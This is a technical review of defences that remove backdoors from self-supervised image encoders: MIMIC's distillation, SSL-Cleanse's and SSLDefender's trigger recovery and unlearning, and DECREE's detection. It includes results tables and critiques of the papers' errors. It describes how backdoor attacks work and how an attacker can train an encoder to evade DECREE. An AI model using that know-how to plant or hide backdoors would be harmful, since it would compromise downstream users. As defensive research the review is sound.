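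For each layer, MIMIC estimates the mutual information between the layer's output h and the embedding z. Both are long lists of numbers, so nobody can calculate the quantity directly from 2,000 images. MIMIC uses MINE, a method that trains a small extra network T to find a lower bound:

$$I(h;z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\,[T(h,z)]-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\bigl[e^{T(h,z)}\bigr]$$

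Training pushes T to give high scores to matched pairs, where h and z come from the same image, and low scores to mismatched pairs, where they come from different images. The better T can tell them apart, the higher the bound, which equals the true mutual information only if T is the best possible function.

MIMIC trains a new T for each of the K layers, which gives K estimates m₀ to m_{K−1}. It then converts them into weights:

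$$\beta_l=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\,\frac{m_l-\bar m}{\sigma(m)}$$

Here m̄ is the mean of the estimates, σ(m) is their standard deviation, and α₀ and α₁ are constants. If four layers have estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 0.5, the weights are 0.33, 0.78, 1.22 and 1.67. Estimates of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give the same weights, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. With α₀ still at 1, an α₁ above about 0.75 would make the first layer's weight negative, and training would then push the student's attention map at that layer away from the teacher's.

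### The three-part loss

With the weights fixed, MIMIC trains the student g to imitate the teacher f on the clean images. The loss is

$$L=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$$

$$L_0=1-\cos\bigl(f(x),g(x)\bigr)\qquad L_2=\sum_{l=0}^{K-1}\beta_l\,L_{\mathrm{att}}^{(l)}$$

L₀ pulls the student's embedding of each image towards the teacher's. L₁ is the ordinary contrastive loss, applied to the student alone, which teaches it to tell the clean images apart. L₂ is the sum over layers of L_att, the attention loss from neural attention distillation, with each layer's loss multiplied by its weight β. Han, Sun and colleagues call L₀ and L₁ together the clone loss.

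Varying the two constants hardly changed accuracy, while ASR fell as either constant grew. MIMIC reduced ASR effectively when λ₁ was above 0.4 and λ₂ above 1,000. With λ₂ at 1,000, the third part of the loss would contribute 400 if each of four attention maps were off by only 0.1 and the weights averaged 1, whereas L₀ can never exceed 2. Unless α₀ is tiny, most of the early training is therefore spent matching attention maps, and the embeddings play a small role.

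### Why the information cannot grow with depth

Han, Sun and colleagues estimated the mutual information layer by layer in a backdoored ResNet-18. With clean images it rose from the first layer to the last, and with triggered images it stayed close to zero throughout. They conclude that the useful features sit mostly in the last layer, and they support this with a theorem. If h_l is the output of layer l and the encoder has n layers, then

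$$I(h_0;z)\le I(h_1;z)\le\cdots\le I(h_{n-1};z)$$

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, under which processing cannot add information. An encoder passes the image through its layers in sequence to produce the embedding, so any information an early layer shares with the embedding must pass through the later layers. A later layer must therefore share at least as much information with the embedding as an earlier one does.

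The theorem is correct, but it can't support the conclusion. The proof doesn't depend on whether the images are clean, so the same inequalities hold for triggered images. If the inequalities showed that the useful features are in the last layer, they would also show that the backdoor is there.

The inequalities also allow the quantities to be equal, and in an ordinary encoder they are. The layers after layer l turn its output into the embedding by a fixed calculation, so z = G_l(h_l) for some function G_l. Someone who knows h_l can work out z exactly, which leaves no uncertainty about it. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so

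$$I(h_l;z)=H(z)-H(z\mid h_l)=H(z)-0=H(z)\qquad\text{for every } l$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the layer. If a clean set has 2,000 images and no two have the same embedding, every layer has about 11 bits of mutual information with the embedding. This is also true of triggered images, as long as their embeddings differ at all.

The equality fails only if something random happens between the layers, such as dropout, which switches off units at random, or if information can bypass a layer. ResNet-18 has shortcuts around pairs of layers, so the output of a single layer inside a pair does not determine the embedding. The encoder isn't a simple chain there, so the theorem's assumption also fails. The equality holds at the end of each block, where the paths rejoin.

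The measured rise must therefore come from the estimator. The last layer of a ResNet-18 is only about an averaging step away from the embedding, so a small network can easily learn to match the two. To match the first layer's output with the embedding, T would have to reproduce nearly all of the encoder's computation, which a small network won't learn from 2,000 training images. MINE is roughly measuring how easily the embedding can be read off each layer.

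The low line for triggered images has a similar explanation. A backdoored encoder gives triggered images almost identical embeddings, so T has almost nothing to match at any layer. The gap between the two lines confirms that the attack worked, but it doesn't show which layers carry the backdoor.

Zaugg (2024) estimated mutual information while training image classifiers and used the data-processing inequality to check the estimates. Values that rise with depth pass this check. A deterministic encoder allows a stricter check, because its correct profile is flat and any slope is estimation error. MIMIC's formula amplifies this error because it divides by the standard deviation, which spreads the weights out however small the differences between layers are.

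### What the ablation shows about the weights

The experiments that removed parts of MIMIC are more informative than the theorem, because a method can work even if the reason given for it is wrong. Han, Sun and colleagues ran them with a CIFAR-10 encoder and the GTSRB traffic-sign task. Removing either the information-based weights or the attention loss raised ASR, and removing either half of the clone loss lowered accuracy. With the clone loss alone, ASR was 69.04%, which is the main evidence that a fresh student can inherit a backdoor.

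The weights seem to help on this task, but we can't tell from the experiment whether mutual information is the reason. The estimates would rise with depth in almost any encoder, clean or backdoored, so the scheme amounts to giving deeper layers more weight. Fixed weights that rise with depth, chosen without an estimator, might do equally well. Nobody seems to have tried this, or the obvious control of shuffling the estimated weights among the layers.

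The overall strength of the attention loss could also explain part of the effect. MIMIC's weights always average α₀. If the version without them gave every layer a weight of 1 and α₀ was above 1, removing the weights also weakened the attention loss. The tests of λ₂ showed that a weaker attention loss raises ASR on its own.

The deepest layers are probably not the safest ones to copy. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* cut off an encoder at four depths and found that ASR rose steeply with depth, alongside accuracy. MIMIC gives most weight to the layers where that backdoor was strongest. If copying them does no harm, the more likely reason is that attention maps on clean images carry little of the backdoor at any layer. That would also explain why the attention loss lowers ASR even when the teacher is fully compromised.

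### Results against seven other repairs

Han, Sun and colleagues compared MIMIC with seven other repair methods, giving each 2,000 clean images. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD) adjust the backdoored weights, and NAD uses a fine-tuned teacher as a guide. MOTH and an adapted version of DECREE, Feng and colleagues' detector, search for the trigger and then train the model to remove its effect. MEDIC trains a new student model, as MIMIC does.

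The table gives accuracy and then ASR, both in percent. The columns headed "all six" average over two pre-training sets with three tasks each. The other columns leave out the two combinations that use SVHN, where repairs often raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the encoder's quality.

| Repair | BadEncoder, all six | BadEncoder, without SVHN | SSL-Backdoor, all six | SSL-Backdoor, without SVHN |
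|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30 / 97.67 | 81.45 / 96.77 | 72.92 / 50.68 | 78.18 / 40.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.17 / 17.54 | 74.97 / 9.79 | 70.37 / 16.94 | 76.91 / 11.30 |
| Fine-pruning | 69.64 / 20.99 | 76.06 / 10.32 | 70.44 / 20.48 | 77.35 / 15.24 |
| NAD | 71.48 / 18.69 | 76.67 / 11.08 | 70.78 / 17.31 | 76.53 / 10.51 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 69.29 / 32.49 | 70.78 / 33.87 | 70.70 / 13.74 | 73.63 / 12.91 |
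| MOTH | 59.21 / 24.59 | 59.69 / 12.81 | 63.23 / 19.28 | 63.15 / 16.63 |
| DECREE | 68.71 / 78.10 | 73.72 / 91.21 | 65.91 / 14.71 | 69.38 / 11.27 |
| MEDIC | 65.79 / 13.95 | 70.72 / 6.38 | 66.28 / 10.57 | 71.64 / 8.83 |
| MIMIC | 76.77 / 8.14 | 78.64 / 4.62 | 74.46 / 9.84 | 78.00 / 7.68 |

MIMIC has the highest average accuracy and the lowest average ASR in every column. Its small accuracy gain after BadEncoder comes from SVHN. Without that task, MIMIC loses 2.8 points of accuracy after BadEncoder and 0.2 after SSL-Backdoor. Both losses are small for a student that began with random weights and was trained on only 2,000 images.

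MIMIC's lead over plain fine-tuning is smaller than the overall averages suggest. Without SVHN, MIMIC is 3.7 points more accurate after BadEncoder and 1.1 points more accurate after SSL-Backdoor, and its ASR is 5.2 and 3.6 points lower. With an STL-10 encoder and GTSRB after SSL-Backdoor, fine-tuning did better, leaving an ASR of 4.80% compared with MIMIC's 5.23%. The paper highlights MIMIC's ASR of 1.36% against BadEncoder with a CIFAR-10 encoder and GTSRB, and gives 5.77% as the best result from an existing method. That was MEDIC's result, but fine-tuning had reached 5.00%.

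Differences between such low rates mean little. If the attacker used BadEncoder's default target, MEDIC's 5.77% could consist almost entirely of correctly labelled priority signs. On all six combinations after BadEncoder, MIMIC's ASR is below the share that the default target class alone would contribute, so it shows no sign of a surviving backdoor.

MEDIC's ASR is close to MIMIC's, as we'd expect if random starting weights account for much of the backdoor's removal. Its accuracy is lower by 7.9 points after BadEncoder and 6.4 after SSL-Backdoor, excluding SVHN. MEDIC was designed for classifiers trained with labels, and the MIMIC paper gives little detail about how it was adapted. MIMIC's contrastive loss may explain some of the accuracy gap, since it lets the student learn from the images themselves.

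MIMIC's student was also more accurate than the warm-up student that *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* recommends, although that student had 2,500 images and a fine-tuned teacher. With CIFAR-10 encoders attacked by BadEncoder, accuracy was 72.22% against 67.16% on STL-10, and 81.33% against 75.36% on GTSRB. Most of the difference probably comes from the teachers. Fine-tuning had lowered the other study's teacher to 68.86% and 78.25%, while MIMIC's teacher, which was not fine-tuned, had 75.98% and 83.37%. In both studies the student ended about two to four points below its teacher. If the attention loss passes on little of the backdoor, fine-tuning the teacher first lowers accuracy and makes the student only slightly safer.

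Han, Sun and colleagues report that the repair also removed backdoors with smaller triggers, of 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 pixels, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. They also tried MIMIC on ordinary classifiers, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and three versions of the BadNets patch attack. ASR fell from 100% to 5.77%, 2.50% and 0.01%, and accuracy fell from about 84% to about 78%.

The last of these ASRs, 0.01%, is oddly low. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to the target class, so a classifier that ignores the trigger and labels most images correctly should score well above that. Either the test left out the target class, which the formula used in other studies includes, or the trigger stopped the classifier recognising that class at all. The paper also gives the clean data as 0.05% of the training set, or 25 images, which is hardly credible and is probably an error for 5%.

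If it does, this experiment gives a rough idea of how much the student gets from its teacher. Li, Lyu and colleagues trained a new classifier on 5% of CIFAR-10 without a teacher and reached 61.21%, 17 points below MIMIC's students. They used a smaller network, which may explain part of the difference. There is no such comparison for encoders.

Among these studies, only *Poison-then-Hide* reports a test of MIMIC by another group. It adapted MIMIC, using a clean or pruned reference encoder, and brought ASR below 4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images afterwards raised ASR again, to 47% in the worst case.

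### Repairing an encoder that was never attacked

Han, Sun and colleagues also applied MIMIC to a clean CIFAR-10 encoder. Accuracy fell from 75.31% to 72.22% on STL-10 and from 82.42% to 81.33% on GTSRB, but rose to 75.32% on SVHN. All three final accuracies are identical to those for the encoder attacked with BadEncoder.

The two sets of figures match to the second decimal on all three tasks, most likely because one was copied from the other, by mistake or because the authors ran the experiment only once. Using the same random seed and clean images would not explain the match, because the paper's other results show that the choice of teacher matters. When the teacher was a CIFAR-10 encoder attacked with SSL-Backdoor, the student's accuracy on the same tasks was 75.12%, 76.86% and 69.96%, each three to five points away from the matching figures.

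If the original set belongs to the backdoored encoder, the main results stand, but the accuracy lost by repairing a clean encoder is unknown. If it belongs to the clean encoder, three of the six accuracies in MIMIC's BadEncoder average are wrong. The average loss of 2.8 points without SVHN would then also be in doubt, because two of the four results behind it are among those three. The STL-10 encoders, for which the paper reports no clean-encoder test, are unaffected. With those encoders, MIMIC lost 2.8 points on GTSRB and 2.6 on CIFAR-10.

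The clean-encoder test also omits the attack success rate (ASR), which would show how much of the ASR remaining after MIMIC comes from the trigger's appearance and the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

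## Recovering the trigger and training it away

Fine-tuning and distillation use only clean images, so they never train the encoder on images that contain the trigger. In trigger unlearning, the defender searches for a pattern that activates the backdoor, adds it to clean images, and trains the encoder to embed each image as if the pattern were not there.

### Searching for a pattern without labels

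DECREE, the detector that Feng and colleagues built, relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives almost the same embedding to every image carrying the trigger. It describes a candidate pattern by a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a set of colours t. The stamped image is

$$x\oplus(m,t)=(1-m)\,x+m\,t$$

The search looks for the smallest mask that makes a batch of N unrelated images embed alike:

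$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(f(x_p\oplus(m,t)),\,f(x_q\oplus(m,t))\bigr)>0.99$$

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. Feng and colleagues write the mask the other way round, marking what to keep of the original picture, but minimising that sum would make the pattern as large as possible. A small pattern is enough to give different pictures similar embeddings in a backdoored encoder, whereas a clean encoder needs a large one, for instance one that covers most of each picture.

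DECREE flags an encoder when the trigger mask it recovers is smaller than a tenth of the largest possible input. It caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders, wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones, and took 15 to 20 seconds per CIFAR-10 encoder. Those backdoors were strong, and Feng and colleagues warn that the method may miss SSL-Backdoor, where the effect is weaker, and CTRL, where the trigger covers the whole image. An attacker can also train an encoder to evade detection. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty for similar embeddings to BadEncoder, the recovered mask grew to 0.14, above the threshold of 0.1, but ASR on STL-10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

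The search returns a pattern that has the same effect as the trigger but may look quite different from it. This is enough for detection, which uses only the pattern's size. But repair works only if an encoder trained to ignore the recovered pattern also ignores the attacker's trigger.

### One pattern per cluster

*SSL-Cleanse*, by Zheng and colleagues, targets the two poisoning attacks that DECREE tends to miss. It searches for a trigger as Neural Cleanse does, but uses clusters of embeddings in place of classes.

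The repairer embeds the clean set and groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that has to be given the number of clusters, K. To choose K, SSL-Cleanse tries several values and gives every image a silhouette score,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the image's average distance to the rest of its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The program plots the mean score against K, scales both to run from 0 to 1, and picks the K at which the curve is farthest from a straight line between its ends. On ImageNet-100 this gave 20 clusters instead of 100. Averaging each score with its neighbours gave 100, and detection accuracy rose by 30 points to 80%. Zheng and colleagues knew the right answer, though. Someone repairing an encoder with photographs of unknown variety could not check it.

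For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse then searches for two patterns. It takes an image x_i from the cluster and an image x_j from outside it, adds the pattern to x_j, and minimises

$$-\cos\bigl(f(x_i),\,f(x_j\oplus(m,t))\bigr)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term pulls the stamped image towards the cluster, and the second keeps the pattern small. The other search replaces ‖m‖₁ with ‖m·t‖₁, which measures the pattern's total strength instead of its area. This search suits CTRL, whose trigger is faint but covers the whole image.

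SSL-Cleanse then compares the K patterns by how far each lies from the median, in units of the typical deviation:

$$M_i=\frac{|u_i-\mathrm{median}(u)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}\bigl(|u-\mathrm{median}(u)|\bigr)}$$

where u_i is the size or strength of pattern i. If five clusters need patterns of 30, 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels, the median is 110 and the median deviation is 10. The 30-pixel pattern scores 5.4, and no other scores above 1.4. SSL-Cleanse keeps a pattern if it is much smaller than the rest and its score exceeds 2, and treats its cluster as the likely target class. If no pattern qualifies, it declares the encoder clean.

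### The unlearning loop

The repair uses two copies of the suspect encoder. The first, f, stays fixed, while the second, f′, is trained to become the repaired encoder.

For each clean image x, the program makes two randomly altered views. It sends the first, x₁, through the fixed copy. Before making the second, it adds a recovered pattern to the image with a probability of one half, and it sends the result, x̂₂, through f′. The loss is the negative similarity of the two outputs:

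$$L=-\mathrm{sim}\bigl(f(x_1),\,f'(\hat x_2)\bigr)$$

Training updates only f′, and the program then moves on to the next image. The last line of the printed algorithm updates f instead, which contradicts the text and is presumably a mistake.

The fixed copy still contains the backdoor, but it receives only clean views, which a backdoored encoder embeds almost normally. Its outputs can therefore serve as targets for f′. Matching them on stamped images trains f′ to produce the same embedding despite the pattern, and matching them on unstamped images preserves its ordinary behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found that an even split between stamped and unstamped images worked best.

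The algorithm never stamps an image with the pattern recovered for the image's own cluster. That pattern would send the image to the cluster it already belongs to, so training on the stamped image would teach f′ little. The algorithm stamps each image before cropping and resizing it, so the pattern appears at various places and sizes. This probably helps against SSL-Backdoor, which puts its patches at random positions.

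Like distillation, the loop trains a student to match a teacher's embeddings, but here the student f′ starts as a copy of the teacher, including its backdoor. Removing the backdoor therefore depends almost entirely on the recovered pattern. If the encoder already ignored that pattern, f′ would only be trained to match embeddings it already produces, and the backdoor would remain.

### How well SSL-Cleanse repairs

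Zheng and colleagues tested encoders pre-trained with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2. The table averages the three, with accuracy and then ASR in percent.

| Pre-training set and attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | 83.11 / 42.82 | 81.94 / 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 81.78 / 73.27 | 80.74 / 1.58 |
| ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor | 60.77 / 33.37 | 59.64 / 0.31 |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 52.28 / 41.93 | 50.86 / 0.28 |

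The repair lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points on average. The mean ASR of 0.3% in the abstract is for ImageNet-100 alone, and on CIFAR-10 the mean is 1.2%.

These ASRs are not comparable with the 8 to 10% that MIMIC leaves, because Zheng and colleagues count only triggered images that the classifier mislabels as the target, not target-class images that it labels correctly. Even without a backdoor, ordinary mistakes would give a small ASR. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 82% accuracy gets 18% of the images wrong, and if those errors fall evenly on the ten classes, 1.8% of all images are mislabelled as the target. The same calculation gives 0.4 to 0.5% for ImageNet-100. After repair, the ASR is at or below these levels, so no backdoor is measurable.

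The repair also worked when the classifier's dataset differed from the pre-training dataset. For a CIFAR-10 encoder attacked by SSL-Backdoor, it reduced ASR from 36.55% to 1.84% on STL-10 and from 38.28% to 1.03% on GTSRB, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 1.0 points respectively. The GTSRB result is hard to interpret because SSL-Backdoor ties the trigger to a class in the pre-training data, and CIFAR-10 has no traffic sign classes.

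SSL-Cleanse needs more clean images than the distillation methods. Zheng and colleagues gave it 10% of the pre-training data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and about 12,700 for ImageNet-100. With less data, detection is the first step to get worse. Against CTRL on CIFAR-10, SSL-Cleanse detected 38 of 50 backdoored BYOL encoders with 10% of the data and 28 with 5%. On ImageNet-100, the trigger search took about 20 minutes and the unlearning took 7, using two graphics cards.

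### What the detector misses

SSL-Cleanse repairs only encoders in which it finds an outlying pattern. Zheng and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean encoders for each combination of attack, dataset and pre-training method. On ImageNet-100, the detector missed 12 to 16 of the 50 SSL-Backdoor encoders and 4 to 8 of the CTRL encoders, depending on the pre-training method. On CIFAR-10, it missed 11 to 14 of the CTRL encoders, and the reported accuracies imply that it missed 15 to 19 of the SSL-Backdoor encoders.

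The ASRs after repair cannot include the backdoored encoders that the detector missed. For SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, it missed 42 of 150, or 28%. If those 42 had the typical ASR of 33.37% and were left unrepaired, the average over all 150 would be about 9.6% instead of 0.31%. The same calculation gives about 5.6% for CTRL. These averages are still a little misleading, because a person repairing a single encoder gets one that is either almost clean or exactly as dangerous as before.

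Skipping the outlier test and unlearning the patterns of all the clusters would probably reduce accuracy. Most of those patterns are large, because they have to change a picture of one thing enough that the encoder represents it as another. Training the encoder to ignore them would therefore train it to ignore real differences between images. The test also wrongly flagged 7 or 8 of every 50 clean ImageNet-100 encoders. Those would go through an unnecessary repair, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how much this harms them.

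SSL-Cleanse was designed for attacks that only poison the data, so it was not tested on BadEncoder. It might not work there, because it searches only for patterns that move images into one of the clusters in the clean set, and a BadEncoder target need not lie in any of them.

### SSLDefender: a generator of patterns

Zhang and colleagues tested SSLDefender, published in 2025, against BadEncoder as well as poisoning attacks. Like DECREE, it looks for a pattern that makes stamped images embed alike, and it needs no clusters. Instead of adjusting one pattern directly, it trains several small networks, the generators, that turn random noise δ into patterns. Writing S for the average similarity of a batch of stamped images, the loss is

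$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\max(0,\,\epsilon_i-S)-\eta\, I\bigl(G_i(\delta);\delta'\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Each generator G_i has its own threshold ε_i, between 0 and 1, and the first term stops affecting the generator once S passes that threshold. The second term, weighted by η, rewards mutual information between the pattern and the noise. This information would be zero if a generator produced the same pattern whatever the noise, so the reward pushes it towards varied patterns that all have the effect.

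As printed, the loss would train the generators to make stamped images less alike, because Zhang and colleagues define their similarity term with a minus sign and then subtract it. The version above assumes that this is a misprint. The loss also has no penalty on the pattern's size, so a pattern covering the whole image would minimize it. The generators or the stamping step must therefore limit the size.

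Unlearning again involves a teacher and a student. The teacher is a copy of the backdoored encoder, fine-tuned on clean images, and the student starts from the backdoored weights. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\widetilde W\bigl(P^S_{\text{clean}},P^S_{\text{stamped}}\bigr)+\beta\,\widetilde W\bigl(P^S_{\text{clean}},P^T_{\text{clean}}\bigr)$$

The first term brings the student's embeddings of stamped images close to its embeddings of clean ones. The second keeps the student's embeddings of clean images close to the teacher's.

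W̃ is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two clouds of points are. To compute it, both clouds are projected onto a line in a random direction, and the projected values are sorted and compared in order, smallest with smallest and so on. The result is averaged over many directions. This is much easier than comparing the high-dimensional clouds directly, because sorting numbers takes little computation.

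The distance compares the clouds as wholes and ignores which image produced which point. Suppose the student places two clean images at 0 and 1 on a line, and their stamped versions at 1 and 0. The sorted values are the same, so the distance is zero, although each stamped image is where the other belongs. In principle, an encoder could therefore satisfy the first term and still confuse triggered trucks with triggered horses. ASR would look good because triggered images no longer pile up in one class, but accuracy on triggered images could be poor. Zhang and colleagues say they use that accuracy to judge the defence when the classifier's task differs from the pre-training data, but the results they give for those tasks are ASRs.

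### SSLDefender's results

On a CIFAR-10 encoder pre-trained with BYOL and attacked with BadEncoder, repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.99% to 1.89% and raised accuracy from 83.20% to 84.08%. Across nine combinations of pre-training method and dataset, repair reduced BadEncoder's average ASR from 98.1% to 1.7% and average accuracy from 71.5% to 70.3%. Average ASR after repair was slightly higher for SSL-Backdoor, at 5.3%, down from 31.2%.

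Accuracy fell by more than the average in some settings, including by 6.0 points on Tiny-ImageNet with BYOL after BadEncoder, and by 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 with MoCo after CorruptEncoder, another poisoning attack. The 0.88-point gain in the headline result is too small to mean much, because the undefended encoder's accuracy ranged from 83.20% to 87.52% as Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size.

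The results on downstream tasks other than CIFAR-10 can be compared with MIMIC's. These figures are for CIFAR-10 encoders attacked with BadEncoder and list accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Task | SSLDefender, before | SSLDefender, after | MIMIC, before | MIMIC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 77.58 / 99.97 | 77.54 / 3.06 | 75.98 / 99.73 | 72.22 / 8.86 |
| GTSRB | 82.00 / 98.80 | 79.58 / 0.63 | 83.37 / 99.09 | 81.33 / 1.36 |
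| SVHN | 71.22 / 98.87 | 64.96 / 5.97 | 68.71 / 99.02 | 75.32 / 12.31 |

SSLDefender loses almost no accuracy on STL-10, while MIMIC loses nearly four points. The two are close on GTSRB. The ASRs may not be comparable, because Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as counting misclassified images, which would exclude images from the target class.

The method also worked against triggers that cover the whole image. Repair lowered the attack success rate of a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies from 89.79% to 0.62%, and that of a random-noise trigger from 92.17% to 1.04%. Zhang and colleagues say they try to recover a pattern that carries the same knowledge of the backdoor, not the attacker's exact trigger.

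On a small encoder, recovering the trigger took 63 seconds and 100 epochs of unlearning took 112 seconds, compared with 1,601 seconds for 100 epochs of retraining. Unlearning reportedly ran for 500 epochs, in which case a full repair would take about ten minutes.

### Clean images from the test set

Zhang and colleagues gave the repairer clean images from the test set, probably 5% of it. If they then scored the repaired encoder on the whole test set, some of the test images had already been used to repair it.

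For CIFAR-10 this would be 500 of the 10,000 test images. If the repaired encoder led to the right label for all 500 and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise by at most 5% of the 16.8 points by which the encoder had fallen short of 100%. That is 0.84 points, almost all of the reported gain of 0.88. If "5%" instead means 5% of the training set's size, the repairer had 2,500 test images and the limit is 4.2 points. The true effect is probably far smaller in both cases, since the repair uses no labels.

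The overlap can't explain the fall in ASR, because the ASR would still be about 94% if the repair had protected only the 500 images. If the clean images came from CIFAR-10's test set, the overlap also doesn't affect the tasks in the table above, because the classifier's test images then came from other datasets.

The clean images closely match the pre-training data, which matters because the repair got worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced them with images from other datasets. With GTSRB's traffic signs as the clean set, BadEncoder's ASR after repair was 6.60% and accuracy was 73.47%, against 1.89% and 84.08% with CIFAR-10 images. For SSL-Backdoor, the repair reduced ASR only from 30.93% to 18.48% and lowered accuracy by 17 points. STL-10, which shares most of its classes with CIFAR-10, gave better accuracy but still left an ASR of 15.24%. Someone who doesn't know what the encoder was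 trained on should expect results closer to these.

Some of the other experiments contain errors. A comparison of four network architectures shows identical accuracies for all four attacks, none above 71%, although the main results report 87.42% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after SSL-Backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also name SSL-Cleanse as a baseline but report no results for it, and they misdescribe it as a method that filters poisoned data before retraining. No published experiment here compares their method with SSL-Cleanse.

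### Which parts of SSLDefender matter

Two ablations separate the pattern's contribution from that of the rest of the method. In one, Zhang and colleagues removed each half of the unlearning loss in turn, using CIFAR-10 encoders pre-trained with SimCLR. The table gives accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Loss used | SSL-Backdoor | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 77.04 / 27.93 | 80.98 / 98.92 |
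| Match stamped to clean images only | 70.33 / 4.90 | 73.54 / 0.94 |
| Match the teacher on clean images only | 75.47 / 19.96 | 79.11 / 65.27 |
| Both | 76.44 / 4.36 | 81.16 / 0.58 |

Training on stamped images removes the backdoor, but on its own it lowers accuracy by about seven points. The encoder can match stamped images to clean ones by giving all images similar representations, and that half of the loss does not prevent this. The teacher restores the lost accuracy but removes only part of the backdoor.

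The other ablation kept both halves but replaced the recovered pattern with each of three random patterns of similar structure. For the BYOL encoder whose attack success rate had been 98.99%, the random patterns reduced it to 41.44%, 51.25% and 77.44%, while the recovered pattern reduced it to 1.89%. Accuracy was about 84% in every case.

Random patterns may not contribute to the reduction in ASR. Matching the teacher on clean images, without any pattern, had already brought ASR down to 65.27% in the first ablation, and the three results lie on both sides of that figure. The comparison is rough, since the two ablations used different pre-training methods.

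### Unlearning the wrong pattern

DECREE's patterns are less random, but they work poorly for repairing encoders. Han, Sun and colleagues recovered one for each of their backdoored encoders and trained the encoder to neutralise it. For encoders attacked with BadEncoder, this reduced the average ASR over six combinations of encoder and task only from 97.67% to 78.10%, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 points. The ASR stayed between 82% and 99% in five of the six cases and was 21.54% in the sixth, on SVHN, where even a clean encoder has a high ASR.

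Plain fine-tuning on the same 2,000 images left an average ASR of 17.54%, so this repair did much worse than one that used no pattern. This may be because fine-tuning with the contrastive loss disturbs the whole encoder, including its backdoor, while a loss built around one pattern changes only what that pattern affects.

Han, Sun and colleagues write that they neutralised the trigger by *reducing* the similarity between clean and stamped images, which would make the encoder respond to the pattern more strongly. They probably meant reducing the difference, but if their code did reduce the similarity, we can learn little about DECREE's patterns from the 78.10% figure.

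Zhang and colleagues also tried DECREE's patterns in their own unlearning procedure, with a stricter stopping rule for the search. On an STL-10 encoder attacked with BadEncoder, ASR fell from 96.75% to 35.23% and accuracy from 67.04% to 64.16%. They compare this with 1.86% ASR and 73.50% accuracy for SSLDefender. However, those two figures match their result for a BYOL encoder, while the "before" figures match a SimCLR one. SSLDefender left the SimCLR encoder with 1.95% ASR and 67.39% accuracy. With these figures, the gap in ASR is about the same, but SSLDefender's apparent six-point gain in accuracy over the attacked encoder shrinks to 0.35 points.

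Both studies found DECREE's pattern inadequate, but their results differ on how much of the backdoor survived. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned teacher may have removed some of the backdoor, which would explain part of the difference.

Against SSL-Backdoor, the recovered pattern probably contributed little to the drop in ASR. Han, Sun and colleagues got an average ASR of 14.71% with it, down from 50.68%, but fine-tuning alone had reached 16.94% with accuracy 4.5 points higher. Most likely almost any further training weakens this backdoor. A large benefit from the pattern would also be surprising because DECREE has trouble detecting SSL-Backdoor.

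Han, Sun and colleagues also adapted MOTH, which recovers triggers repeatedly while it repairs the model, to work without the labels MOTH normally uses. On encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, their version left an average ASR of 24.59%, far below DECREE's but still above fine-tuning's, and average accuracy fell by 17 points. With a CIFAR-10 encoder, accuracy on GTSRB dropped from 83.37% to 56.64%.

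### Why the pattern decides the outcome

A single training step shows what a recovered pattern has to do. Let r be the recovered pattern and t the attacker's trigger. For simplicity, suppose that the loss is half the squared distance between f′(x ⊕ r), the embedding of the stamped image, and f(x), the embedding it should have. Call the difference between them e_r. Let J_r be the matrix of derivatives of f′(x ⊕ r) with respect to the encoder's weights, and J_t the same matrix for the real trigger. One step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJ_rᵀe_r, so the embedding of an image with the real trigger moves by approximately

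$$\Delta f'(x\oplus t)\approx-\eta\,J_t\,J_r^{\mathsf T}\,e_r$$

The repair makes no progress if e_r is close to zero, meaning that the pattern barely affects the encoder, as happens with random patterns. It also fails if e_r is large but J_tJ_rᵀ is small, because the pattern then moves the embedding through different weights than the trigger does, and the encoder unlearns a weakness that the attacker did not use.

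The formula doesn't depend on the trigger's appearance, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the method removed frequency triggers without copying them. This also suggests why DECREE's patterns can be used to detect a backdoor and yet fail to repair it. DECREE's search keeps only as much of a pattern as it needs to make embeddings alike. If a third of the attacker's white square is enough, the search may return only that third, and an encoder trained to ignore that third may still respond to the full square. None of these studies measured this, but SSLDefender's generators would be less prone to the problem because their loss rewards them for producing many different patterns.

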